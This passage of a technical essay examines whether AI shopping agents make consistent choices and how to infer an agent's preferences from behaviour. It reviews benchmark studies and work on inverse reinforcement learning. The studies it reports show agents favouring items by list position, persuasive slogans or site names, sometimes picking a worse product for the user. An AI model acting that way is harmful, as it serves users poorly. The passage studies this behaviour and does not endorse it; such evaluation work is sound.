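If every session ends in a purchase, a difference of 92.7 points means the agent buys the first product about 96% of the time, and a difference of −47.4 points means it buys the second about 74% of the time. Thirty people who chose from the original pairs favoured the first product by 4 points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

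In the original pairs, only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect, and two of those were only just significant. When both rating and price were equal, 13 did, and 12 of those favoured the second product. The last two columns give a cleaner comparison because they use the same pairs. Equalising the prices made the order effect larger in 14 models, all except Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek R1.

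Much of this behavior fits a ranking with ties. An agent that compares ratings and prices, and takes the last product it saw when both are equal, violates extensionality only among products it regards as equally good, so its order effect does the user little harm. For GPT-4.1 Nano, however, neither a higher rating nor a lower price made a significant difference to its choices. It behaved almost exactly like the agent that always takes the first item.

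The direction of an order effect also gives a clue to where it arises. An agent that favours the first product may never have looked at the other tab, and only its log can show whether it compared the two. If the agent favours the second product, it has seen both pages, so the bias is more likely to come from how it chooses than from how it searches.

The agents were much more sensitive to ratings than people were. In the original pairs, a higher rating made o4 Mini 81 points more likely to buy a product, compared with 5 points for people. When ratings were equal, price often decided the choice. Llama 4 Maverick's preference for the cheaper product, for example, rose from 30 points to 93. Cherep and colleagues describe these responses as strong biases, which they may be for a user who cares about other things. But they aren't evidence of inconsistency, because an agent that always takes the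 higher-rated product, and the cheaper one if the ratings are equal, is following a fixed ranking and will pass every test of alpha.

A small change to that rule would make the agent's choices cyclic. Suppose the agent takes the cheaper product when two ratings are within 0.1 of each other, and the higher-rated product otherwise. Drive x has 4.8 stars and costs $120, y has 4.7 stars and costs $100, and z has 4.6 stars and costs $80. The agent takes y over x and z over y, but x over z. ABxLab's pairs can't reveal such a cycle. The original pairs are neighbours in a list sorted by price, so they never match the cheapest of three products with the most expensive, and in the matched sets no product appears in more than one pair.

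Persuasive text also had large effects. With ratings and prices equal, a line such as "This product is a best seller!" raised the chance of purchase by roughly 10 to 60 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models. The most effective line attributed a recommendation to Wirecutter, a product-review site. Whether this counts against a stable ranking depends on the line's content. A sensible buyer may respond to an expert recommendation because it is information about the product. A response to "Available only for the next hour" is closer to a framing effect, because that line gives no information about which product is better.

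Some of these responses changed when the user had stated a preference. In an experiment with six models, telling the agent that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated the effect of the added text. Telling it that the user valued them highly made the agent follow the text nearly every time and largely ignore price and rating. The stated preference acted more like a switch to a different ranking than an adjustment to how much each factor counted.

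### When the source of an item decides

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent favours items from certain websites when other items meet the request equally well. The researchers gave 12 models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Qwen3.5 27B, a total of 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or academic papers. The agents wrote their own search queries. Each query returned up to ten results, and the agent could select one or more of them or search again if none was suitable.

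The researchers control for position by rotating the search results. If a search returns ten items, the agent sees the list in ten separate runs. Between runs, every item moves down one place and the last item moves to the front, so each item appears once in every position. The researchers then compare two items from different websites that satisfy the same requirements. For each position, they record whether the agent selected each item when it appeared there. A statistical model combines these comparisons into a score for each website. A score of +10 means that the agent would select an item from that site 10 percentage points more often than a comparable item from an average site.

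Rotation needs few runs, but it leaves nearly every item next to the same neighbours in all ten. If an agent likes an item better when it follows a bad one, this would look like a preference for the item itself. A tester who suspects this should add some random orders.

All 12 models preferred Walmart, with scores from +11 to +25. Ten preferred Booking.com, and six avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh the request. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the agent avoided, the median model selected the worse item 68% of the time. The rate was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

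The preference depends partly on the site's name. It weakened when the researchers hid web addresses and site names in the same lists. In all three domains, every model selected the same item more often when the researchers gave it the name of a preferred site than when they gave it the name of an avoided one.

None of this violates extensionality if the tester counts the website as a relevant feature of the product. Walmart's product carries Walmart's name wherever it appears in the list, so a ranking that includes the website can explain the preference. If the tester doesn't count the website, the same item under two labels is one option presented in two ways, and the same behaviour violates extensionality.

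Part of an agent's preference for certain websites seems to come from guessing at facts that a listing leaves out. Song and colleagues found that supplying the missing information reduced the preference, and so did a prompt that countered preconceptions about the site. If the agent is guessing, its apparent ranking of websites can change with how much each listing discloses, even if it cares only about price and quality. Song and colleagues also showed that an agent learns to prefer a site if the better item in its training examples comes from that site more often than from others, and that balancing the examples can reduce an existing preference.

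### Rewritten descriptions and lists of tools

An agent that chooses among software tools, such as two rival search services, reads a list much like a product feed. Each tool has a name, a description written by its developer, and a position in the list. The product experiments are only indirect evidence about tool choice, but they suggest a tester should vary the order of the tools and the wording of their descriptions.

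Allouah and colleagues measured how much a product's title affects an AI buyer's choices. They gave an AI model the sales figures and features of one product in each category and asked it to improve the title without inventing any features. They ran the same 200 shuffled trials with the old and new titles. The new title raised the product's share by an average of 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The change in share wasn't significant in three quarters of the combinations of category and model, but it was often large in the rest.

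For example, the new title of a mouse pad moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front and called the pad "large", which its measurements already implied. The pad's share of purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about 5 points for Claude Sonnet 4, and didn't change significantly for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pad was the same and the title added almost no new facts, so an observer who defines options by their features should count GPT-4.1's response as a failure of extensionality.

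The same reasoning applies to tools. If the order of the list changes which tool the agent calls, the agent isn't extensional. If a new description changes the call, the tester first has to check whether the description contained new information about what the tool does. Tools also raise a problem that purchases don't, because an agent can call one tool, dislike the result and call another. The first and last calls may then point to different rankings, so the tester should decide beforehand which one counts as the choice.

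### Conditions that these designs don't test

ACES always shows eight products, ABxLab's main experiments always use two, and the rotations in the source-preference study keep each list of results intact. None of these designs removes an option and offers the agent the rest, so they don't test alpha or regularity. (Cherep and colleagues also ran a small experiment with three products.)

The good fit of the conditional logit in ACES can't substitute for a test of regularity, because the model assumes that the odds between two products, in given positions, don't depend on what else is on the page. Regularity follows from this assumption once positions are fixed. Researchers could test regularity by deleting one product from the grid and repeating the trials, as long as the other seven stayed in place and left a visible empty space. If the remaining products moved up to fill the space, the position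 effects alone could produce a violation.

These experiments also leave open how a step limit affects the agent's choices. ACES has no step limit. ABxLab allows ten actions in every condition, and most sessions end well before that, so its results don't show what a tighter limit would do. Wadi and Ma varied reasoning effort, but that determines how much the agent thinks, while a step limit determines how much it can look at.

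The inductive condition is untested because these layouts can hardly violate it. In ACES every product is in direct view, so any choice satisfies the condition. In ABxLab each tab holds a single product, so whichever product the agent buys is necessarily the one it would have taken from that tab alone. A choice can violate the condition only when some part of the layout holds several options out of view, as a second page of results does. The agents in Song and colleagues' study can reach such a list by searching again. To test the condition there, a tester would have to save the second list, offer it to a fresh agent with only the remaining steps, and see whether that agent selects the same item.

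## What a failed test says about the agent's values

Suppose an agent takes drive b from the full menu of four and switches to c when a sells out. It has violated alpha, so no fixed ranking explains its choices from the menus as the tester described them. The agent may still have a fixed ranking, because a violation like this has at least five possible explanations:

- **A real limit.** The agent has a stable ranking, but a cap on pages or actions kept it from the best drive.
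- **A limit the tester described wrongly.** The tester thinks the agent read whole pages, for example, but its software cut each page off halfway.
- **Noise.** The agent usually follows its ranking and sometimes slips.
- **A procedure that responds to layout.** The agent satisfices, say, or favours the top of the page.
- **No single ranking.** The agent has cyclic preferences, or follows a rule like that of the traveller who strikes out inferior resorts.

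The tester can narrow these down by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Raise the step limit | Shuffle the layout | Show everything at once | Repeat the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real limit | Violations disappear once the whole menu is within reach | Choice depends on which drives come within reach | Violations disappear | Same choice |
| Limit described wrongly | Little change if a different limit is the one that matters | Choice changes in ways the assumed limit doesn't predict | Violations disappear only if the hidden limit does | Same choice, unless the hidden limit varies |
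| Noise | Violations continue | No systematic change | Violations continue | Choices vary, but the most common ones fit a ranking |
| Response to layout | Little change | Choice follows position or paging | Paging effects disappear, position effects remain | Same choice |
| No single ranking | Violations continue | Choices from pairs stay the same, others may change | Violations continue | Same choice |

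Repeating runs first makes sense, because noise makes the other comparisons harder to interpret. The tester can then put the whole menu on one page. If the violations disappear, the agent either ran out of steps or stopped turning pages before it had to, and a higher step limit will help only in the first case. If the violations remain, the tester can shuffle the drives on the page. An agent that picks the same drive from each menu regardless of order, and still violates alpha, has no single ranking of the drives as the tester has defined them.

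That last qualification matters because a hidden rule in the prompt, such as a ban on buying the cheapest drive on offer, can produce this pattern. Under that ban, an agent that prefers cheap drives takes the second-cheapest from every menu of two or more, whatever the limit or layout, on every run.

### Why behaviour alone can't identify a preference

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's limits, habits and biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and wants to infer R.

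Three pairs of planner and reward fit any behaviour π at all:

- The reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is the negative of that one, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.
- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner follows π out of fixed habit, whatever the reward.

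These pairs are artificial, but we can also reverse both the ranking and the choice rule in a sensible explanation. The step-limited agent inspects the first two drives on a menu. It takes B from {A, B, C} and {A, B}, and C from {A, C} and {B, C}. It might rank C over B over A and take the best drive it has inspected, or rank A over B over C and take the worst. Both explanations predict the same choice from every menu at every step limit, so further tests of this kind can't separate them. The second explanation adds a step limit to Rubinstein and Salant's example of a person who minimises their own happiness.

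More data would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation would not identify the right pair either. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Applying a planner to a reward produces the behaviour, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three artificial pairs consist of the behaviour plus a few lines of code, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in a sensible pair adds almost nothing to its length.

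Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. The fixed habit is still among the simplest explanations when the program's running time is counted. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the habit, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the other two artificial pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would accept for a human is more complex than the artificial ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers change what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it may not apply to a simple shopping agent. If the agent's code amounts to "inspect two drives and take the better one", the sensible explanation may be about as short as any. But its reversed version is about as short too, so we still can't use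 simplicity to choose between them.

Every pair that fits makes the same predictions, so an observer who only wants to predict purchases doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to act on the agent's values. Suppose a developer gives the inferred ranking to a faster program that can inspect every drive. That program should buy C under the sensible explanation and A under the reversed one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever such a program does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

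Persuasive text raises the same difficulty. If adding a line such as "best seller" to any product makes an agent buy it, the agent may value best sellers, or the text may have overridden a ranking that hasn't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann count an influence as overriding a person's reward function when it leads the person to act in a way that scores poorly on that function. An observer can apply this definition only if they already know the reward function.

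### What the tester can assume about the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which observation can't supply. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants, so people must share such assumptions.

A tester who sets the agent's limits and logs its sessions can replace some of these assumptions with facts, and can choose the most informative limits and menus. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates a similar idea. Its algorithm repeatedly picks start and goal conditions so that the resulting behaviour reduces uncertainty about an unknown constraint.

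The tester doesn't control how the agent chooses among the drives it can see. The agent could take the best, the worst, or whichever its training made habitual. If it sees every drive on one page and takes the same one whatever order they are listed in, it is reasonable to assume that it ranks that drive highest, but its choices can't prove this. Asking the agent for its reasons doesn't remove the need for an assumption, because its answer is more behaviour, and the same three artificial pairs fit that too.

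Evidence about how an agent reaches its choice can reveal more about its values than the choice alone. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine that Alice, who holds a strong poker hand, calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates that chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below a half. Her cards are strong and Bob seems confident, so she calls in both cases, but she uses a different algorithm in each.

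This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance. An engineer can check this in a short shopping script, but it is much harder to check inside a language model, where the quantities have no labels. Training offers another check. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, then recovered that level from the model's choices. Because they had set the level themselves, they could compare it with the result. The match supports their assumptions about the planner, at least for that model and task.

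### When the observer assumes the wrong menu

Reward inference, usually called inverse reinforcement learning in machine learning, means estimating an agent's goals from its behavior. Most methods assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the observer is wrong about which options the agent chose from. In the paper's example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper pack with more peanuts concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

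The robot in the study models the person's choices with the conditional logit, as Buchanan and Foster did. The probability that the person chooses an option with reward r is proportional to exp(βr), and a higher β means fewer mistakes. The robot includes options the person never considered in this calculation and treats them as if the person had rejected them.

Suppose a shop sells drives at $80, $90, $120 and $150, and an agent that prefers cheap drives can't open the page with the $80 and $90 ones. It takes the $120 drive. The observer sets β to 1 and starts out undecided between two hypotheses, that a drive loses one point for every $20 of its price or that it gains one.

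| Menu the observer assumes | Probability the observer gives to "prefers cheap drives" |
|---|---|
| $120, $150 (correct) | 82% |
| $80, $90, $120, $150 | 31% |
| $80, $90, $120 | 10% |

The observer's error is largest with the last menu, which might come from an out-of-date catalogue. This menu includes cheaper drives the agent never saw and leaves out the more expensive one it rejected. The agent prefers cheaper drives, but its purchase is the most expensive one on this list, so the observer becomes fairly confident that it prefers expensive drives.

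Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated each 24 times. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they could think of across a grid with patches of lava, and the robot inferred the person's reward and then acted on it. Regret is how much worse the robot did than one that knew which routes the person had considered. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

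| Class | Set the robot assumed, compared with the person's | Did the person's set include the best route? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Larger | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Larger | No | 0.228 |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no harm. But in class B3, which includes the out-of-date catalogue, regret reached 24.7 in one case. Swapping the two sets turns class A1 into class A2. If the person would choose the same option from either set, the swap also turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero if both versions are equally likely.

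"Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference" suggests that a robot should err on the side of assuming a large choice set, which makes class B3 less likely. The paper's argument is that a larger set contains at least one option worse than the chosen one, as long as the person had more than one to choose from. An agent with a step limit of one has no alternatives, so an observer who assumes the full menu can infer its ranking backwards. In the example with drives, assuming the whole catalogue reduces the error, but the observer still favours the wrong conclusion. Where a log shows which drives the agent saw, the tester should therefore use the log instead of assuming a larger set.

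### When the model of behaviour is wrong

An observer can know which options an agent has and still misjudge how it chooses among them. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses how much error three standard models of behaviour tolerate. One model assumes that the agent always acts optimally. The Boltzmann model assumes that it takes more valuable actions more often, according to the formula above. The maximal causal entropy model assumes that it maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

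The optimality model must be exactly right for the observer to rely on what it implies about the agent's reward. The Boltzmann model can be partly wrong and still identify the best behaviour by that reward, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A satisficer can fail this condition because it regularly passes up a better drive for an acceptable one higher on the list. If the observer wants the full ordering from best behaviour to worst, the Boltzmann model must be right about everything except β.

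None of the three models is robust to a wrong assumption about the agent's discount rate, which is how much less the agent values a reward for each step it has to wait. Suppose a drive on page one is worth 8 points and a drive on page two is worth 10, but the agent counts anything a page away at three quarters of its value. It compares 8 with 7.5 and buys from page one. An observer who assumes that the agent doesn't mind waiting wrongly infers that the first drive is worth more to it.

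The models also become unreliable if the observer is wrong about what each action leads to. An observer who overestimates the step limit, for example, thinks the agent can open another page when the session is about to end.

These results require the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal behaviour, so a slightly wrong discount rate might do only slight harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures how far apart two reward functions are, and finds that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. It does not show how often this happens. A later overview, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which wrong models caused large errors, but better models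 reduced them.

Even when the model is right, behaviour identifies a reward only up to a "potential" that depends on the state, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). For an agent that doesn't discount future rewards, we can add 5 points for arriving at page two and subtract 5 for leaving it. The two cancel by the end of the session, so the agent behaves as before, and no observer can tell whether it likes page two for its own sake.

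An ambiguity like this is harmless in the shop where the observer made the inference, but it can cause errors elsewhere. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that if the reward could be any function, an inferred reward doesn't reliably carry over to slightly different environments with other constraints. Restricting the possible rewards solves the problem. A tester could assume, for instance, that the agent's reward depends only on the listed features of the drive it buys, which rules out a bonus for visiting page two.

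Varied tests also help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that an inferred reward transfers to new environments if the environments in the data differ enough from one another, even when the observer can't fully identify the reward. Behaviour also doesn't settle what the agent believes about its environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take under new conditions, given that uncertainty.

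### Inferring limits and preferences together

An observer can list the ways an agent might depart from rationality and infer which apply along with its preferences, instead of assuming that it is rational. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for a simulated person looking for lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. The person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, so they may prefer the café from a distance but the donuts once they are next to the shop. Someone who foresees the temptation may take a longer route to avoid it.

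In one test, the person went to the donut shop twice and to the café once, by the long route. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The model by Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because temptation explains both the detour and the donut visits. Of 50 people who saw the same three episodes, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points.

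The same method can infer false beliefs. In another case, the person may head for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed, then settle for the café. A shopping agent might open a listing, find that the drive has sold out and buy another. Its clicks would then be better evidence of its ranking than its purchase would be. However, the method depends on the observer's list of possible biases. If the real cause isn't on the list, the observer has to attribute its effects to preferences, noise or the wrong bias.

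A step limit has to be treated differently from noise. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that goes to an orange star when the route is easy to find and settles for a blue one when it isn't, although the orange star is no further away. A Boltzmann model can't explain this switch with any value of β, because the probability it gives an action depends on how valuable the action is, not on how hard it was to find.

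One method for inferring an agent's reward assumes that the agent runs a known kind of search and stops when its search budget runs out. For each possible budget, the observer works out what an agent with a given reward would do. The observer then looks for the reward and the distribution of budgets that make the agent's actual behaviour most likely.

We can do this by hand for the step-limited agent. The six possible rankings of A, B and C and three possible limits make 18 combinations. Only the ranking C, B, A with a limit of two produces the agent's four choices. The answer is this precise because the choices violate alpha. With a limit of one, the agent's choices would have satisfied alpha, but eight of the 18 combinations would fit them, including all six rankings with a limit of one. A failed test can therefore reveal more about an agent's ranking than a passed one, if the observer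 is right about the kind of search. Here the observer assumes that the agent takes the best drive it has inspected, and only that assumption rules out the reversed ranking.

Jacob and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. The method predicted 44% of moves exactly, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the agents' look-ahead limits almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that the remaining errors came entirely from the values it inferred for the exits. Even though the agents searched exactly as the method assumed, it inferred their limits better than their goals.

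The advantage was much smaller with human data. In chess, the method predicted 44.17% of moves when players were grouped by rating, compared with 43.77% for the best alternative. The inferred budgets were still informative, since they rose with player strength and the time allowed per move. But Jacob and colleagues assumed that every player wanted to win, so the chess results don't show that the method can discover an unknown goal.

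### Inferring what an agent may not do

In constraint inference, the observer looks for highly rewarding behaviour that the agent could have chosen but didn't. The observer either knows what the agent wants or infers it along with the constraints. If an agent that likes cheap drives never buys from one cheap seller, the reason may be a rule against that seller.

The inferred constraint may not be the rule the agent follows. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the method recovers all the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures. For example, a driver who avoids hitting trees also avoids being so close to a tree, at such a speed, that a crash is certain. Any driving that avoids crashes also avoids these states, so safe driving can't show which of the two the driver's rule is about.

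Suppose a shopping agent fails if it runs out of actions before making a purchase, and buying takes two actions, one to open a listing and one to put the item in the cart. A competent agent with only two actions left never turns to a new page of results, because it would then have too few actions to buy anything. An observer may record this as a rule against turning the page with two actions left. If the shop introduces one-click buying, the agent can turn the page and still buy, so the recorded rule is too strict. Qadri and colleagues draw the same conclusion for robots, where a constraint learned under one set of dynamics doesn't simply transfer to another.

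A second error is to treat an option as forbidden because nobody happened to choose it. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) present a method that infers shared constraints and individual preferences together. They simulated 20 walks across a small grid, half by a walker who liked grass and half by one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither walker had visited. An observer of shopping agents could likewise mistake an unpopular drive for a prohibited one.

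A tester can check for this with the same drastic price cut that reveals overlooked drives. A forbidden purchase in a mock shop does no real harm, but such checks may be dangerous with robots. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) notes that current methods often rely on costly or unsafe exploration, and that even a method that avoids exploration during training needs behaviour that may break the unknown constraint.

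*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows that knowing how much better one demonstrator performs than another rules out more of the rewards that would otherwise fit their behavior. But someone has to judge the performance, so this information again comes from outside the agent's choices.

### Keeping part of the ranking

If no single ranking fits the agent's choices, some comparisons may still be worth keeping. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose ranking x above y if the agent never chooses y when x is available. This rule needs no model of how the agent chooses, and under weak assumptions its comparisons never form a cycle. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends the approach because it respects choice directly, without assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to verify.

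A model-based rule begins with an account of the procedure. Manzini and Mariotti's 2007 model, in the version that Rubinstein and Salant use, is the traveller's procedure of elimination followed by choice. The observer can infer both stages from choices:

- If the agent takes y from a menu, and adding x makes it switch to a third option, then x eliminates y.
- If neither of two options eliminates the other, the one the agent takes from the pair is better in the final comparison.

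We can compare the rules on a small dataset, the traveller's choices among three resorts. The traveller chooses a from {a, b, c}, a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}.

| Pair | Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | a above b | a above b in the final comparison |
| b and c | b above c | b eliminates c |
| a and c | Undecided | c above a in the final comparison |

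The rules differ on a and c. Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank them because the traveller chooses a from the full menu but c when only a and c are available. The other two comparisons can't be chained to put a above c. Under the two-stage model, the choice from the full menu gives no evidence about a and c, since b had already eliminated c. The model therefore gives more information, but it doesn't produce a single ranking. Someone still has to decide whether the traveller's welfare depends on the reason for eliminating c or on the final comparison.

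Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks the step-limited agent's options B and C above A but leaves the order of B and C undecided. This ranking is correct but incomplete. The two-stage model cannot explain the agent's choices. Adding A to {B, C} makes the agent switch from C to B, so under that model A would have to eliminate C, yet the agent chooses C from {A, C}. The tester at least learns that the model is wrong. With a step limit of one, however, the agent never contradicts itself, and Bernheim and Rangel's rule returns its whole ranking in reverse.

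A model-based rule is the better choice when the tester can confirm the agent's procedure from its code or log. Otherwise, the tester can shuffle the layout and apply Bernheim and Rangel's rule to sessions in which the whole menu was in view. That rule ranks a above b only if the agent never chooses b when a is available, which is too strict for an agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent takes a over b in 29 runs out of 30, the single exception leaves the pair undecided. The tester should therefore apply the rule to the most common choice from each menu and layout.
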